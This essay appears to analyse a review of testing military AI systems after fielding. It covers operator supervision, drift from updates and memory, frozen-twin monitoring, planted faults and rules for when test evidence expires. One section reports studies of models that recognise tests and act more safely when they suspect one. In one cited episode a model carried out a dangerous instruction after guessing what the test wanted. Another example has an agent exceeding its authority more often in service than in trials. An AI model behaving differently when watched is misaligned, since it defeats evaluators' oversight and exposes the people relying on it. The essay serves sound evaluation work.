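The review identifies supervisability as a problem but does not assess methods for testing it. This is partly because people can calibrate their reliance on a system only against a measured baseline, and partly because such methods would require research with human participants, which the review's collection of practices did not cover. Until there are criteria for adequate supervision, the review concludes, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence, without evidence that the operator oversees anything.

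The point about baselines is only partly persuasive. Testers who don't know how an agent will behave next year can still plant ten bad proposals this week and count how many the officers reject. They could also use situation-awareness questions and timed interventions. But they can't assume that this week's count will hold once the agent has six more months of memories.

### What changes after fielding

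Updates are the most visible change. Speakers told the National Academies committee that a model's performance could change significantly with every update. The committee explained that most AI models do not learn by themselves in the field, but people may retrain them there and must then repeat earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. New data usually helps, but corrupted or poisoned data can make a model less reliable. Even an update that improves average performance may lead the crew to look for errors in the wrong places, because they have learned where the old version made mistakes.

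Memory can change a system without any software update. In another of the review's examples, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships from one watch to the next. The officer who takes over inherits the agent's past guesses along with its observations and cannot tell them apart. Because the software is the same, nothing in current practice prompts a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the system as the testers saw it but would also remove the feature the navy wanted.

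Crews also find new uses for a system. Helmer and colleagues note that operators consistently surprise designers by how they use equipment, or by not using it. Soldiers at the drone-supervision station might start treating a road with no "launcher" labels as safe for supply lorries. The lorry drivers' safety would then depend on how many real launchers the software missed, which the trial did not measure because it tested only whether operators stopped false reports of launchers.

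Manual skill may fade as well, leaving an operator who disengages the system unable to do its job. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The sergeant's equivalent task would be sorting twelve tracks by hand. A trial held in the month after training would overstate how well she could do this two years later, so testers should include some operators who have relied on the software for a long time.

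### Monitoring a fielded system

The Department of Defense's manual requires a plan for monitoring each system after fielding and criteria for when to test it again. Test organisations must also support timely detection of changes in the data, automated alerts, and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version restores the software but not the conditions in which it was tested, since operators who joined after the update may never have used the old interface.

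Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen twin of an agent with memory, which is a copy of the system exactly as it was at approval. Staff periodically give both copies the same sample of real inputs and compare what they do. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 5 of 200 inputs through randomness alone. If the fielded copy disagrees with the frozen one on 6, that is little sign of change, but 30 would call for an investigation. Some of the disagreements may be improvements, since an agent that has learned of a destroyed bridge ought to choose a different route. Staff also need to keep the original baseline, because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline.

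A frozen twin cannot detect changes in the crew. To detect those, the unit can plant faults in simulator sessions, as at the drone-supervision station. Suppose ten operators face one fault each month, and the unit investigates if three or more miss it. If the true success rate is still 90%, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 7% of months. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the rule has a 62% chance of detecting the decline in the first month and an 85% chance within two. A stricter rule would detect the decline sooner but raise more false alarms.

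### A rule for when a result lapses

Monitoring achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The review proposes defining the conditions under which evidence expires and naming the people responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One idea it borrows from other industries is a change plan that authorises a limited range of modifications in advance, like those the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices.

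An expiry rule for the airfield might apply to the claim that ordinary crews stop at least 90% of wrong engagements with up to six tracks on the screen. The result lapses as soon as any one of the rule's conditions is met.

| What changes | The result lapses when |
|---|---|
| Time | Six months have passed since the trial |
| Software | Anyone changes the classifier, the screen or the cancel command |
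| Crew | More than 40% of operators have joined since the trial, or the course gets shorter |
| Workload | More than six tracks appear in over 5% of the hours in automatic mode |
| Enemy | Intelligence staff confirm a new kind of decoy or jamming |
| Use | The crew gives the system a task outside the function allocation |
| Monitoring | Operators miss three or more of the ten faults planted in a month |

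The thresholds are illustrative, but a programme can derive some of them from its own records. If 8% of operators leave each month, about 39% will have left after six months, so the time limit and the crew limit are reached at about the same time.

Suppose the trial ends on 1 March and its result is valid for six months, until 1 September. On 12 May, the contractor changes the colours on the screen. The result lapses that day, and the crew has to approve every launch by hand. The classifier and the cancel command have not changed, so testers can keep their evidence on both and repeat only the trial of wrong labels, using operators from several bases. They finish on 26 May. The new result lasts until 26 November, but the evidence on the cancel command still expires on 1 September.

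This rule has drawbacks. Approving each launch takes time, and a result could lapse in the middle of an attack. The programme could let the official extend the result by two weeks in writing, so that someone is accountable for the extra risk. Units would also have a reason to hide a lapse, since they would lose automatic mode if they reported it. The programme should therefore take as many triggers as possible from records that the crew doesn't control, such as software versions, track counts and staff lists.

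An expiry rule could also help advocates of fast fielding, because an official may be more willing to approve a system early, on limited evidence, if the approval ends automatically. But somebody has to watch for the events that trigger expiry, and government auditors have found programmes whose staff did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

### Models that recognise a test

A crew that knows it is in a trial may watch the screen more closely than usual. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was in a test.

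According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks with simulated robots. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused that difference, a trial that always aroused suspicion would understate the rate of unsafe actions in use by 15 percentage points.

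When a model that suspects it is being tested refuses an instruction, the suspicion may not be the cause, because scenarios that look artificial may also be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found that such suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model first reasoned that the test might call for refusing a dangerous instruction, then concluded that it probably called for carrying the instruction out, and did so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Testers therefore have no standard way to correct results for a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

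Whether a system can recognise a test matters much more for agents built on language models than for the airfield's classifier, which only labels tracks. Good behaviour in an obvious simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that recognises the test may behave differently in service. Testers can make the trial harder to recognise by using real message formats and recorded traffic. After fielding, they can compare how the agent handles similar tasks in the trial and in service. If it exceeds its authority in 2% of the trial tasks and 6% of the real ones, the programme should reopen the agent's approval, whether or not the agent recognised the test.

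### How far narrow claims go

Testers can respond to these problems by making narrower claims. Richard and colleagues agree that such claims can still be supported, provided that the methods behind them mature. "This planning agent is governable" is too broad for any trial to support. A programme has a better chance of supporting a claim about an agent that plans fuel deliveries for one brigade, reads three named databases, cannot add tools or call other agents, and starts each day with an empty memory. The claim might also specify a limit of 40 proposals per officer per shift.

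Each restriction strengthens one of the weakened assumptions. The fixed databases make the inputs easier to specify, the empty memory makes trials on different days easier to compare, and the limit on proposals gives the officer time to check them. Software can enforce most of these restrictions, so the programme does not have to rely on the unit to remember them. Developers of self-driving cars already set similar limits by specifying the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself.

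The review acknowledges a limit to the comparison with cars. Unlike rain, an enemy will study the system's weaknesses, look for situations outside the tested ones and try to create them. A claim about six tracks is of little help when the enemy sends twenty. The unit then has to know that it has left the tested conditions and have another way to defend itself.

Narrow claims also need more people in total. If a programme splits one broad claim of 90% success into 12 narrow ones, and each needs 29 operators who are new to the task, it will need 348 operators. Most programmes cannot find that many, so they will have to test only in the few settings where a failure would do the most harm and restrict the system's use in the others.

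Narrow claims with expiry dates could support most ordinary use at the airfield and the drone-supervision station, because the tasks are limited and the software does not rewrite its own plans. Such claims would cover much less of the use of an agent that a headquarters values for its long memory, growing set of tools and freedom to set its own priorities. A programme can remove those features and test what remains, or keep them and accept that its evidence covers only part of what the agent will do.
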